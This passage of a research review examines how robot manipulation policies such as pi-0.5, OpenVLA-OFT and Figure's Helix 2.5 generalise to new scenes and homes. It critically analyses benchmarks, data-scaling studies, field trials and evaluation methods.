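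One possible explanation is that RIPT-VLA had few failures to learn from. Both policies' standard scores are about 97%, and if RIPT-VLA began practice near that level, only about three rollouts in a hundred failed. It may also have stayed close to the demonstrated paths because they already worked. By contrast, the policy in the pick-and-place study began practising after only 140 demonstrations and had much more to improve. Starting practice from policies of different strength, or moving the arm to random poses before each practice rollout, could test this explanation.

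### Practice in simulation for a real robot

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, combined practice in simulation with demonstrations on a real arm. They first fine-tuned a policy on 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and 1,000 simulated ones. The policy then practised in the simulator, where training minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{practice}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$$

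The second term is the ordinary imitation loss on the real demonstrations, with weight $\beta$. It keeps the policy from drifting towards behaviour that works only in the simulator.

They compared this method with fine-tuning on real demonstrations alone and fine-tuning on the mixture without practice. On a pick-and-place task in familiar scenes, pi-0.5 scored 71.9% with real demonstrations alone, 68.8% with the mixture and 81.3% with practice. Each score comes from 64 trials, so the 9-point difference between practice and real demonstrations alone has a 95% interval of roughly −5 to +24 points.

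The policies differed more when Shi and colleagues used new kinds of object or changed the arm's starting pose. The policy trained only on real demonstrations lost the most performance under both changes, and the one trained with practice lost the least. The team tested five altered starting poses with each of four objects and trained one policy per method, so the results are limited evidence of how much practice helps. Neither test changed the lighting, the table or the camera.

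The study also gives indirect evidence about appearance. When Shi and colleagues left out the real demonstrations at both stages, the policy succeeded in 6.3% of real trials. The simulated objects, materials and lighting did not closely match the real ones, but the physics also differed, so appearance alone does not explain the low score. Still, training in the simulator was not enough to make the policy work in a scene that looked different.

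More varied training images helped less than practice on this task. Shi and colleagues used a video model to produce 1,000 altered versions of the real demonstrations, and the policy trained on them scored 67.2%. A policy trained in simulation with 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds, but no real data, scored 10.9%. Both were tested in the familiar real scene, where more varied training images would not be expected to help much.

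Practice that started from a policy trained without simulated demonstrations failed almost completely, even after more than three million steps. The policy seldom succeeded in the simulator, so it seldom received a useful reward.

### Rewards without practice

An earlier comparison using video games helps separate the effect of rewards from the effect of practice. Procgen is a set of 16 two-dimensional games whose levels a program generates, so researchers can train on some levels and test on others. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) used 200 training levels and 100 new levels for each game.

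The study compared three approaches. In online reinforcement learning, agents learned by playing the training levels. In behaviour cloning, agents learned to copy a million steps recorded from those trained agents. In offline reinforcement learning, agents learned from the same recordings and their rewards, without playing the levels during training.

In these games, behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning, which both learn from fixed recordings, did worse on the new levels than online learning, which learns through practice. They also did worse on the training levels, so a failure to generalise does not fully explain their lower scores on the new ones. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the recorded rewards, but it did worse than cloning on both sets of levels, even when half the recordings came from a weaker player.

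The online players also had 25 million steps of experience, compared with one million in the recordings. However, ten times as many recordings from the same 200 levels raised scores only slightly and left the gap almost unchanged. Spreading a million recorded steps over more levels improved performance on new levels much more, so variety in the training scenes helped even when the players learned only from recordings.

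### Corrections from a person

A person can also teach a policy to deal with its own mistakes. DAgger's corrections cover states that the policy reached by itself, so they can teach a robot to return to its path after a poor grasp. They can also break the copycat pattern. If a car wrongly stayed at a green light, the corrected example pairs a history of waiting with the instruction to move.

Whether corrections help with a new appearance depends on where the person gives them. Corrections in the old kitchen contain no images of any other, so they have the same limitation as practice there. If the person gives corrections in a new kitchen, the added data pairs its appearance with the right actions, which can fix the misreading of the scene and the drift that follows. These corrections may not help in a third kitchen if it looks different again.

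Correcting a robot takes a person's time, and giving a correct label can be difficult because the person has to judge the right movement for a position they did not choose, often while the robot is still moving. Taking over the controls is easier, but a late takeover mainly teaches the robot how to leave a bad position and shows little about how to avoid it. Human corrections can also be combined with practice. Shi and colleagues cite a version of pi-0.6 that learns from both experts' corrections and its own experience in use.

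### Editing images and adapting to the scene

An image editor can remove a distracting mug or replace an unfamiliar background before the image reaches the policy. This requires no new demonstrations or changes to the policy's weights, but the editor has to run while the robot is operating. *RobustVLA* (2025) instead trains a policy to produce consistent actions for altered versions of the same input, and reports that this policy runs 50.6 times faster than BYOVLA, which edits images at run time. The paper also finds that existing methods for visual robustness do not make policies robust to other disturbances, such as errors in the robot's actions.

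Editing can also remove an object the policy needs to see. If the editor erases a mug between the gripper and the bottle, the policy may steer the gripper into the mug. Wrong masks can also send the robot to the wrong object, as when Lee and colleagues' robot pursued a yellow box instead of a toy chicken.

Image restoration tries to undo faults such as blur or noise, but it helps only when the fault leaves enough information to recover the image. It can also add little to the scores of good recent policies on LIBERO-Plus, where image faults make up about a sixth of the tests. Even perfect restoration would raise the average total score of the six models in Wang and colleagues' comparison by only about 2.4 points.

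A policy can also adapt to the scene where it is running. One simple method adjusts the network so that features of the new images have the same average and spread as in training. This could correct a colour cast from a different lamp, but it does not correct for a moved camera, which changes the relation between image and action. Because the new images are not labelled with the right actions, this kind of adaptation can also make a wrong response more consistent.

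Measuring the change directly is safer where possible. Correcting the reported gripper height worked for Zhao, Lu and colleagues because they knew exactly what had changed and which input it affected.

A policy can also be shown an example while it runs. The policy in *StellaVLA* (2026) takes structured demonstrations as part of its input. It scored 85.1% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 75.0% for StarVLA-OFT, the next best policy in the comparison. Their scores differed most on tests that changed the camera position, starting pose or image quality, and were almost the same on tests that changed the layout, lighting or textures. The two policies may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the demonstrations.

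### Planners that call a frozen policy

A planner can also supervise a policy without changing its weights. It observes the scene, calls the policy to carry out one part of the task, checks the result and selects the next step. If the policy misses a bottle, for example, the planner can call it again.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRoboRL*, trained a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters to do this. They first trained it to imitate a larger planner's successful decisions, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task. They tested the resulting planners on LIBERO-Plus without training them on its changes. The last column shows the results for OpenVLA-OFT alone.

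| Factor changed | Untrained planner | After copying | After practice | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 18.0 | 59.2 | 65.8 | 56.4 |
| Starting pose | 20.5 | 70.6 | 75.2 | 31.9 |
| Image quality | 17.2 | 66.2 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| Object layout | 21.2 | 68.4 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Wording | 19.4 | 67.9 | 73.9 | 79.5 |
| Lighting | 21.0 | 68.9 | 75.9 | 88.7 |
| Textures | 17.3 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
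| All tests | 19.2 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 69.6 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, and reinforcement learning added another 5.5 points. The planner did much better than OpenVLA-OFT with new starting poses and somewhat better with moved cameras, but worse on the other five factors. A planner is not necessary for a good result, since Pi-0.5 has scored about 85% on the same benchmark without one.

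The comparison does not include the frozen policy alone on LIBERO-Plus, so it does not show how much robustness the planner added. It also leaves out the planner's results in unchanged scenes, which are needed to measure its generalisation gap. After practice, the planner's scores are similar for all seven factors, which suggests that many failures may have had little to do with the change being tested.

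A poor planner can make a policy worse. On the LIBERO-PRO tests with moved objects and new tasks, the policy succeeded in 50.0% of attempts alone, but in only 18.1% when an untrained planner directed it. With a trained planner, it succeeded in 71.0%. The planner had been trained on other starting states of the same tasks, so the 71.0% is closer to a standard score than the LIBERO-Plus result.

On LIBERO-Plus, the practised planner succeeded in 1,547 tests that the earlier version had failed, but failed 999 that the earlier version had passed. The planner chooses its responses partly at random, so two runs of the same version would also disagree on some tests, and not all of the 999 failures are lost abilities. Still, a better average does not guarantee fewer failures on every task.

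Liu, Xu and colleagues allowed up to 100 planning turns or two hours per attempt. This may have given the planner more chances to recover than the policies acting alone, which have to finish within a few hundred control steps.

### A reasoning model that moves the arm itself

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the separate policy. Their 27-billion-parameter model receives the camera images, reasons in text and specifies the gripper's next pose. A conventional controller then moves the arm there. The model learnt robot control through practice alone, without demonstrations, and its success rate on standard LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%.

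Tang and colleagues compared it with published scores for pi-0.5, which had learnt from demonstrations of every LIBERO task:

| Test | pi-0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9 | 74.4 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7 | 62.2 |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects swapped | 20.8 | 57.5 |
| LIBERO-PRO, new task in a familiar scene | 0.75 | 57.4 |

The two models lost similar amounts on LIBERO-Plus, where most of the changes affect what the cameras show. The reasoning model did far better when the robot had to do something different from the demonstrations. This matches the pattern in the pick-and-place study, but it does not show that practice caused the difference, because the reasoning model is also much larger and could already follow instructions and reason about images before it practised.

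Imitation learning can also improve results with swapped objects if the demonstrations contain the right variety. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) added mirrored and shifted versions of LIBERO scenes in which the same instruction required a different motion. Training pi-0.5 on matched pairs of original and altered scenes raised its average success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, a similar approach raised success at new object positions from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40, with the same number of demonstrations.

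Tang and colleagues also tested their model on a real two-armed robot after practice in simulation alone. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials (60%), compared with 7 for a version that had practised only on LIBERO and none for the original model. The 60% rate is much higher than the 6.3% that Shi and colleagues measured for pi-0.5 without real data, although the tasks and robots differed. The reasoning model's general pretraining may have helped it recognise real objects, and a controller that accepts target poses may have reduced the effect of differences between simulated and real physics.

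On a fast GB300 processor, the model takes about 4.3 seconds to reason before each move. Its successful real-world trials took 7 to 24 moves, which would mean roughly 30 to 100 seconds of reasoning, plus the time to move the arm. These timings are for the model with compressed weights, while the success rates are for the uncompressed model. Less reasoning reduces the delay to about 1.1 seconds per move, but success on LIBERO falls to 21.9%. If an object moves while the model is reasoning, the next action may be aimed at the wrong place.

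## Training in more places, and trials in homes never seen before

Another remedy is to record demonstrations in more places. In Factor World, the largest generalisation gap shrank from about 40 points with 5 training scenes to less than 10 with 100. Xie and colleagues kept the total number of demonstrations the same, so the improvement came from variety. For moving a block to a goal, they used 400 demonstrations per scene with 5 scenes and 20 per scene with 100. Success in the training scenes fell slightly as their number grew, which explains a small part of the narrower gap. Xie and colleagues suggest that a larger network might fit the varied scenes better.

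A simulator can easily generate a hundred scenes, but recording in a hundred real kitchens takes a lot of travel and labour. Researchers have therefore studied how many places a policy needs training data from, and whether recordings of other tasks can provide some of the variety.

### Demonstrations of other tasks

Xie and colleagues trained one policy on all 115,000 of their real-robot demonstrations and another on only the 35.2% (about 40,000) that came from the setting used in their tests. The rest showed skills such as opening a fridge or operating a cereal dispenser, with other objects and backgrounds in view. The two policies did about equally well in familiar scenes, but the one trained on everything did better when the scene changed.

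That policy also had almost three times as much data. To remove this advantage, Xie and colleagues trained a third policy on a random sample of the full dataset, as large as the set from the test setting. Only about 14,000 of its demonstrations came from that setting, but under most changes it did about as well as the policy trained on 40,000 from there. With new distractors, however, it succeeded 44.4% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the other policy. If each rate comes from 36 rollouts, the 95% interval for the difference is about 8 to 49 percentage points, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

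Xie and colleagues conclude that visual diversity from other tasks "dramatically improves generalization", but their comparison between datasets of equal size supports a weaker claim. Adding varied demonstrations to the existing ones helped. Replacing existing demonstrations with varied ones left performance about the same under most changes and lowered it under one. Recordings of other tasks are therefore worth including if they already exist, but the experiment gives no reason to collect fridge-door demonstrations instead of more demonstrations of the target task.

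### How many places, objects and demonstrations

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study of real places. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with a portable hand-held gripper and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on a robot.

Their two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. In the central experiment, they recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each. They trained diffusion policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these place-object pairs and tested each policy in eight new places with new objects. Testers gave up to three points for each step of the task. The score $S$ is the fraction of the available points that the policy earned.

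The shortfall from a perfect score followed a rough power law in the number of pairs $X$:

$$1 - S = \beta X^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is negative. For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. The score with 32 pairs was 0.93. If that point lies on the fitted line, $\alpha$ is about −0.53, and each doubling of the number of places removes about 30% of the remaining shortfall.

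The prediction is based on six points and extends 37 times beyond the largest number of pairs tested. A pure power law also implies that training in enough places would eliminate every failure, including those caused by a poor gripper or inaccurate recordings. Lin and colleagues recognise this problem, but they had too few points to estimate a minimum failure rate as well.

Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 place-object pairs, scores levelled off at about 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per pair. This fits the earlier two-input example, where repeating the same arrangement did not weaken the shortcut. Using several objects in each place helped when there were few places, but with 16 places, four objects in each were hardly better than one. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data in as many places as possible, with one new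 object and 50 demonstrations in each. They expect that more dexterous tasks may need more demonstrations.

Policies generalised more easily to new objects than to new places. When Lin and colleagues varied only the object, eight training objects were enough for a score above 0.8 on unfamiliar ones. Scores rose more slowly when they varied only the place.

They then applied their recommendation to two further tasks, for which four people recorded all the demonstrations in one afternoon. These are the results in eight new places, with five trials in each:

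| Task | Score | Successes in 40 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring water | 0.92 | 34 |
| Placing a mouse | 0.93 | 37 |
| Folding a towel | 0.95 | 35 |
| Unplugging a charger | 0.89 | 36 |

Success rates varied between places with standard deviations of 10 to 19 points. With five trials per place, chance alone would produce about that much variation, so there is no sign that some places were much harder than others. Since no standard score can exceed 100%, the generalisation gaps for these tasks were at most 7.5 to 15 points.

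These gaps are much smaller than most of those on LIBERO-Plus, but the tests left out changes in camera position, which are among the most damaging. The camera is mounted on the gripper, so its position relative to the fingers is the same everywhere. Each policy was also trained on only one task, so it could not fail by doing the wrong task or following an instruction incorrectly.

Pretraining still mattered when the training data came from varied places. On the pouring task, a policy with a large pretrained vision encoder scored 0.90 when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder. It scored 0.03 when they trained the same encoder from scratch and 0.00 when they froze the pretrained one. The zero is surprising, because other researchers' robots have worked with frozen encoders, including CAIP. This encoder may suit the task poorly when frozen. Using a smaller version of the encoder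 lowered the score to 0.66, but enlarging the network that generates the actions did not help.

### Parkour on two university campuses

In *The Neverwhere Visual Parkour Benchmark Suite*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results with a four-legged robot. They scanned more than 60 places on two university campuses and turned the images into realistic simulated scenes with hurdles, gaps, ramps or stairs. They trained policies on about 70% of the scenes and tested them on the rest. They scored the policies by the percentage of marked points on the route that the robot reached.

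One policy, trained on scenes from all four tasks, scored about 85% in those scenes and 30% less in new ones, or about 55% if the 30% means percentage points. Policies trained on a single task scored lower in new scenes by an average of about 50 points on stairs and 10 points when jumping across gaps. The pooled policy's drop falls between these, so it is not clear whether pooling helped.

Training already included random crops, blur and colour changes. It also used DAgger, but only in the training scenes, with corrections from an expert policy that had extra information about the terrain.

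The results do not contradict Lin and colleagues' power law. Each parkour task had only about ten training scenes, and a new staircase is a harder change than a new table. The steps may be a different height, so the robot has to move differently as well as recognise a new appearance. Chen and colleagues conclude that they had too few scenes to train a robust policy.

Adding traffic cones to the simulated images to mark the route also raised the robot's scores in both training scenes and new ones. The cones look the same everywhere, so a policy can rely on them in any scene. This would help on a real campus only if someone marked the route with cones.

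### Pi-0.5 in new kitchens and bedrooms

Most of the results for pi-0.5 so far come from versions that researchers fine-tuned on simulated or laboratory tasks. Physical Intelligence built it to do chores in homes it had never been in. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested it on robots with two arms, a wheeled base and four cameras.

The training data included about 400 hours of such robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including arms fixed in place in other homes, robots in laboratories, and images and text from the web. When the model runs, it first writes a short step, such as "pick up the plate", then generates the movements for it.

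To test the effect of the number of homes, Black and colleagues trained versions with mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They set the training length so that every version used the same number of distinct samples. They tested the versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms absent from the training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed.

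Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. The version trained in 104 locations did about as well as a control version that had trained on data from the test rooms, so by that comparison, working in an unfamiliar room barely reduced average performance.

Each version had trained on data from more homes than its number of locations suggests, because all versions had first trained on the other robot data, which included fixed arms in many homes. Even the version with three locations had therefore learnt from images of many kitchens, though not from a mobile robot's cameras. The experiment shows how much a policy with this earlier training gains from mobile-robot data collected in more places, so it does not show that about a hundred homes are enough for a policy trained from scratch.

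Two further policies, trained without the other data sources, support this reading. Black and colleagues trained one only on mobile-robot data from the 104 locations and the other only on mobile-robot data from the test rooms. Both did much worse than the full model. The second policy was tested in the rooms it was trained on, so the other sources must also help with the chores themselves, not just with unfamiliar rooms.

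The team then ran ten trials of each task in three real homes. Black and colleagues report that the robot consistently succeeded at a variety of tasks and that its performance in the mock rooms was representative of its performance in real ones. Some homes still posed difficulties, such as unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were hard to open. The robot's arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was wiping, and the robot sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly.

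"Success" here usually means progress through a task. In the drawer task, the robot earns one point each for picking up the item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer. A robot that always completed the first three steps but never closed the drawer would score 75% without ever finishing the task. Black and colleagues also removed trials they had cancelled because of robot faults, lack of time or other causes. Removing them is reasonable when comparing policies on the same robot, but someone who wants to know how often a chore gets done would count a robot fault as a failure.

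### What each source of data contributed

Black and colleagues also trained policies without parts of the data and tested each on the household chores in about 40 trials. Performance fell significantly when they removed the data from either fixed arms in other homes or laboratory robots, and it fell further when they removed both. Removing the web data made no significant difference.

The web data mattered more when the robot had to find an unfamiliar object by name. The robot had to put the requested object in a drawer, choosing from five on a counter, such as a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles. The robot training data contained no objects of these kinds. The requested object was further away than the others, so a policy that ignored the instruction should pick it at most about 20% of the time.

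According to Physical Intelligence's post *π0.5* (2025), the full model followed such instructions 94% of the time. The rate fell to 80% without web data, and to 33% without data from other environments and other robots. The version that scored 33% still had the web data, so captions and pictures of funnels were of little use by themselves. The model seems to have needed varied robot data to connect a name to a movement. Leaving out a source also reduces the total amount of data, so some of the loss may come from having less data rather than less variety.

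In another test, when a human expert chose the written steps instead of the model, the robot did no better. This suggests that most of the remaining failures arose while the robot was carrying out a step. But the model may also have learnt to choose steps it carries out well, and a human would not know which those are.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes

On 17 September 2026, Brett Adcock (2026), chief executive of the robot maker Figure, announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its humanoid robots to work there without any new training. The robots ran a new model, Helix 2.5, and their tasks were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels.

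Tencent Tech (腾讯科技), in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, reports that a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job, which for tidying meant putting away all 13 to 15 toys. A trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the data for the three jobs. Figure calls the test "zero-shot" because the homes and objects were new to the robot, but it had learnt all three jobs from data collected elsewhere.

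Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 blinded trials, or 56%, as ifanr (爱范儿) reported in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). If the trials were independent, the 95% interval would be 52% to 61%. They probably were not, because the 14 or so trials in each home shared the same furniture and lighting. In the extreme case where all the trials in a home succeed or fail together, the interval would be about 39% to 72%.

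The company attributes the result to Index, its collection of data on how people move and handle things. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, people contribute to it through a phone app. A policy with the same architecture and the same data for the three jobs, but no training on Index, succeeded only 9% of the time. Since nothing else differed, pretraining on human behaviour caused the improvement. However, the comparison policy started from random weights, which few developers would now do. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a pretrained vision-language model, and a comparison with that starting point would show whether human behaviour data is better than the usual alternative.

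The all-or-nothing rule makes both percentages look low. Suppose a robot has to put away 14 toys and each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$. It completes the job with probability $p^{14}$, so a 56% success rate requires $p \approx 0.96$, and 9% requires $p \approx 0.84$. If each toy earned a point, as in Physical Intelligence's scoring, the same two robots would score about 96% and 84%. The published results for Helix 2.5 and pi-0.5 are therefore not comparable, even though both describe chores in new homes.

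To calculate a generalisation gap for Helix 2.5, Figure would need the model's success rate in the places where the company collected the data for the three jobs. According to ifanr, Helix 2.5 used half as much data for the jobs as Helix 02 and matched, in 30 new homes, the older model's success rate at a single site where Figure had collected training data. This is clear progress from one model to the next, but it doesn't show how well Helix 2.5 does at familiar sites. If it succeeds 60% of the time there, its gap is very small; if it succeeds 95% of the time, the gap is about 39 points.

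The overall rate combines three different jobs, so the rate for any one of them, such as making beds, could be much higher or lower. For example, success rates of 90%, 60% and 18% would also average 56%. The success rate also doesn't measure speed. In Figure's demonstration video, the robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels, as Zhidx (智东西) noted in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

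GeekPark (极客公园), in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), reported that some competitors say the model does not generalise at all. That is hard to reconcile with its 237 complete successes with new homes and new towels, but it may be true of new jobs, since the trial did not include any.

### Field trials and controlled tests

In a controlled test, the designers choose every change, so the test cannot include a difficulty they did not think of. LIBERO-Plus varies seven factors, and none of them is a stiff cabinet door or a narrow gap beside a bed. Lin and colleagues tested in real places partly for this reason, and also because many things change at once in a real place. A trial in a new home measures the combined effect of these changes without assumptions about how they interact.

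When a robot fails in a new home, the trial does not show which difference from the training homes caused the failure. If the robot fails to make a bed, the mattress may be too high, the duvet may be the same colour as the sheet, or the lamp may be in the wrong place. Watching the robot helps only when the cause is visible, such as when its arm blocks the camera's view of a spill. Otherwise, researchers need a controlled test to find the cause.

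Field trials are also small. If each of the 10,030 tests in LIBERO-Plus were a five-minute chore, one robot would need about 35 days of non-stop work to finish them, plus time to reset the room. Conditions in a home also change during the day, so comparing one policy in the morning with another in the afternoon could be misleading. To deal with this, Black and colleagues alternated between policies, while Lin and colleagues started the policies from the same arrangement and chose at random which one to run in each rollout.

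The two methods can be combined, as in Black and colleagues' control version, which had training data from the test rooms. It did the same chores in the same rooms as the other versions, so the difference in performance measures the effect of unfamiliarity, however difficult the rooms are. Researchers could also change one thing at a time inside a rented home, for example by closing the curtains or bringing in a table from the training set.

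### Comparing policies at many sites

Companies choose the homes, tasks and scoring rules for their own trials. RoboArena attempts to provide a shared alternative, in which volunteers evaluate pairs of policies. The blog post *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments of this kind, arguing that they require fewer expensive trials and make it harder to overfit to the benchmark because different people keep supplying new tests.

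The usual way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Elo system from chess. If two policies have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that A wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. Both policies face the same scene, which removes much of the effect of one site being harder than another. But the rating only ranks policies. One that drops the cup near the sink beats one that never picks it up, and a high rating is therefore compatible with a low success rate. The rating cannot provide a generalisation gap either, unless volunteers also run the policies in their training scenes.

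Relying on volunteers can also bias the ratings. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered to assess policies often did not complete all their assigned evaluations. If people are more likely to abandon a comparison when a particular policy is losing, that policy's rating will be too high. More comparisons would not correct this, because the policy's losses would still be under-reported.

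### An outside assessment

The research organisation Epoch AI has reviewed the evidence for many robots task by task. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, published in February, found that developers rarely demonstrate transfer to new places and objects, and advised readers not to assume it. They rated six household tasks:

| Task | Rating | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | New homes and new items |
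| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | New homes and new items |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | New homes for some parts of the task |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Essentially untested |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Essentially untested |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Essentially untested |

Most of the evidence for the top two came from Physical Intelligence. Rivière and Denain noted that pi-0.5 did nearly as well in new homes as a version trained on the test environments, though it often needed more than one attempt. A later model, pi-0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Rivière and Denain also pointed out that Figure had shown its robot tidying only in what looked like a controlled setting. The later trial in 30 homes fills that gap.

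Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would open up a large consumer market. Helix 2.5's 56% is well below that, even though its three jobs are narrower. Robots that pick items in warehouses already exceed 99%, but a company can arrange a warehouse around the robot and keep it that way.

A robot can also face unfamiliar situations in a kitchen where it has trained. Rivière and Denain point out that adapting to the controls of an unfamiliar appliance remains an open problem even for the developers with the best results, as does handling familiar things in an unexpected state, such as a nearly full dishwasher or a plate with dried food on it.
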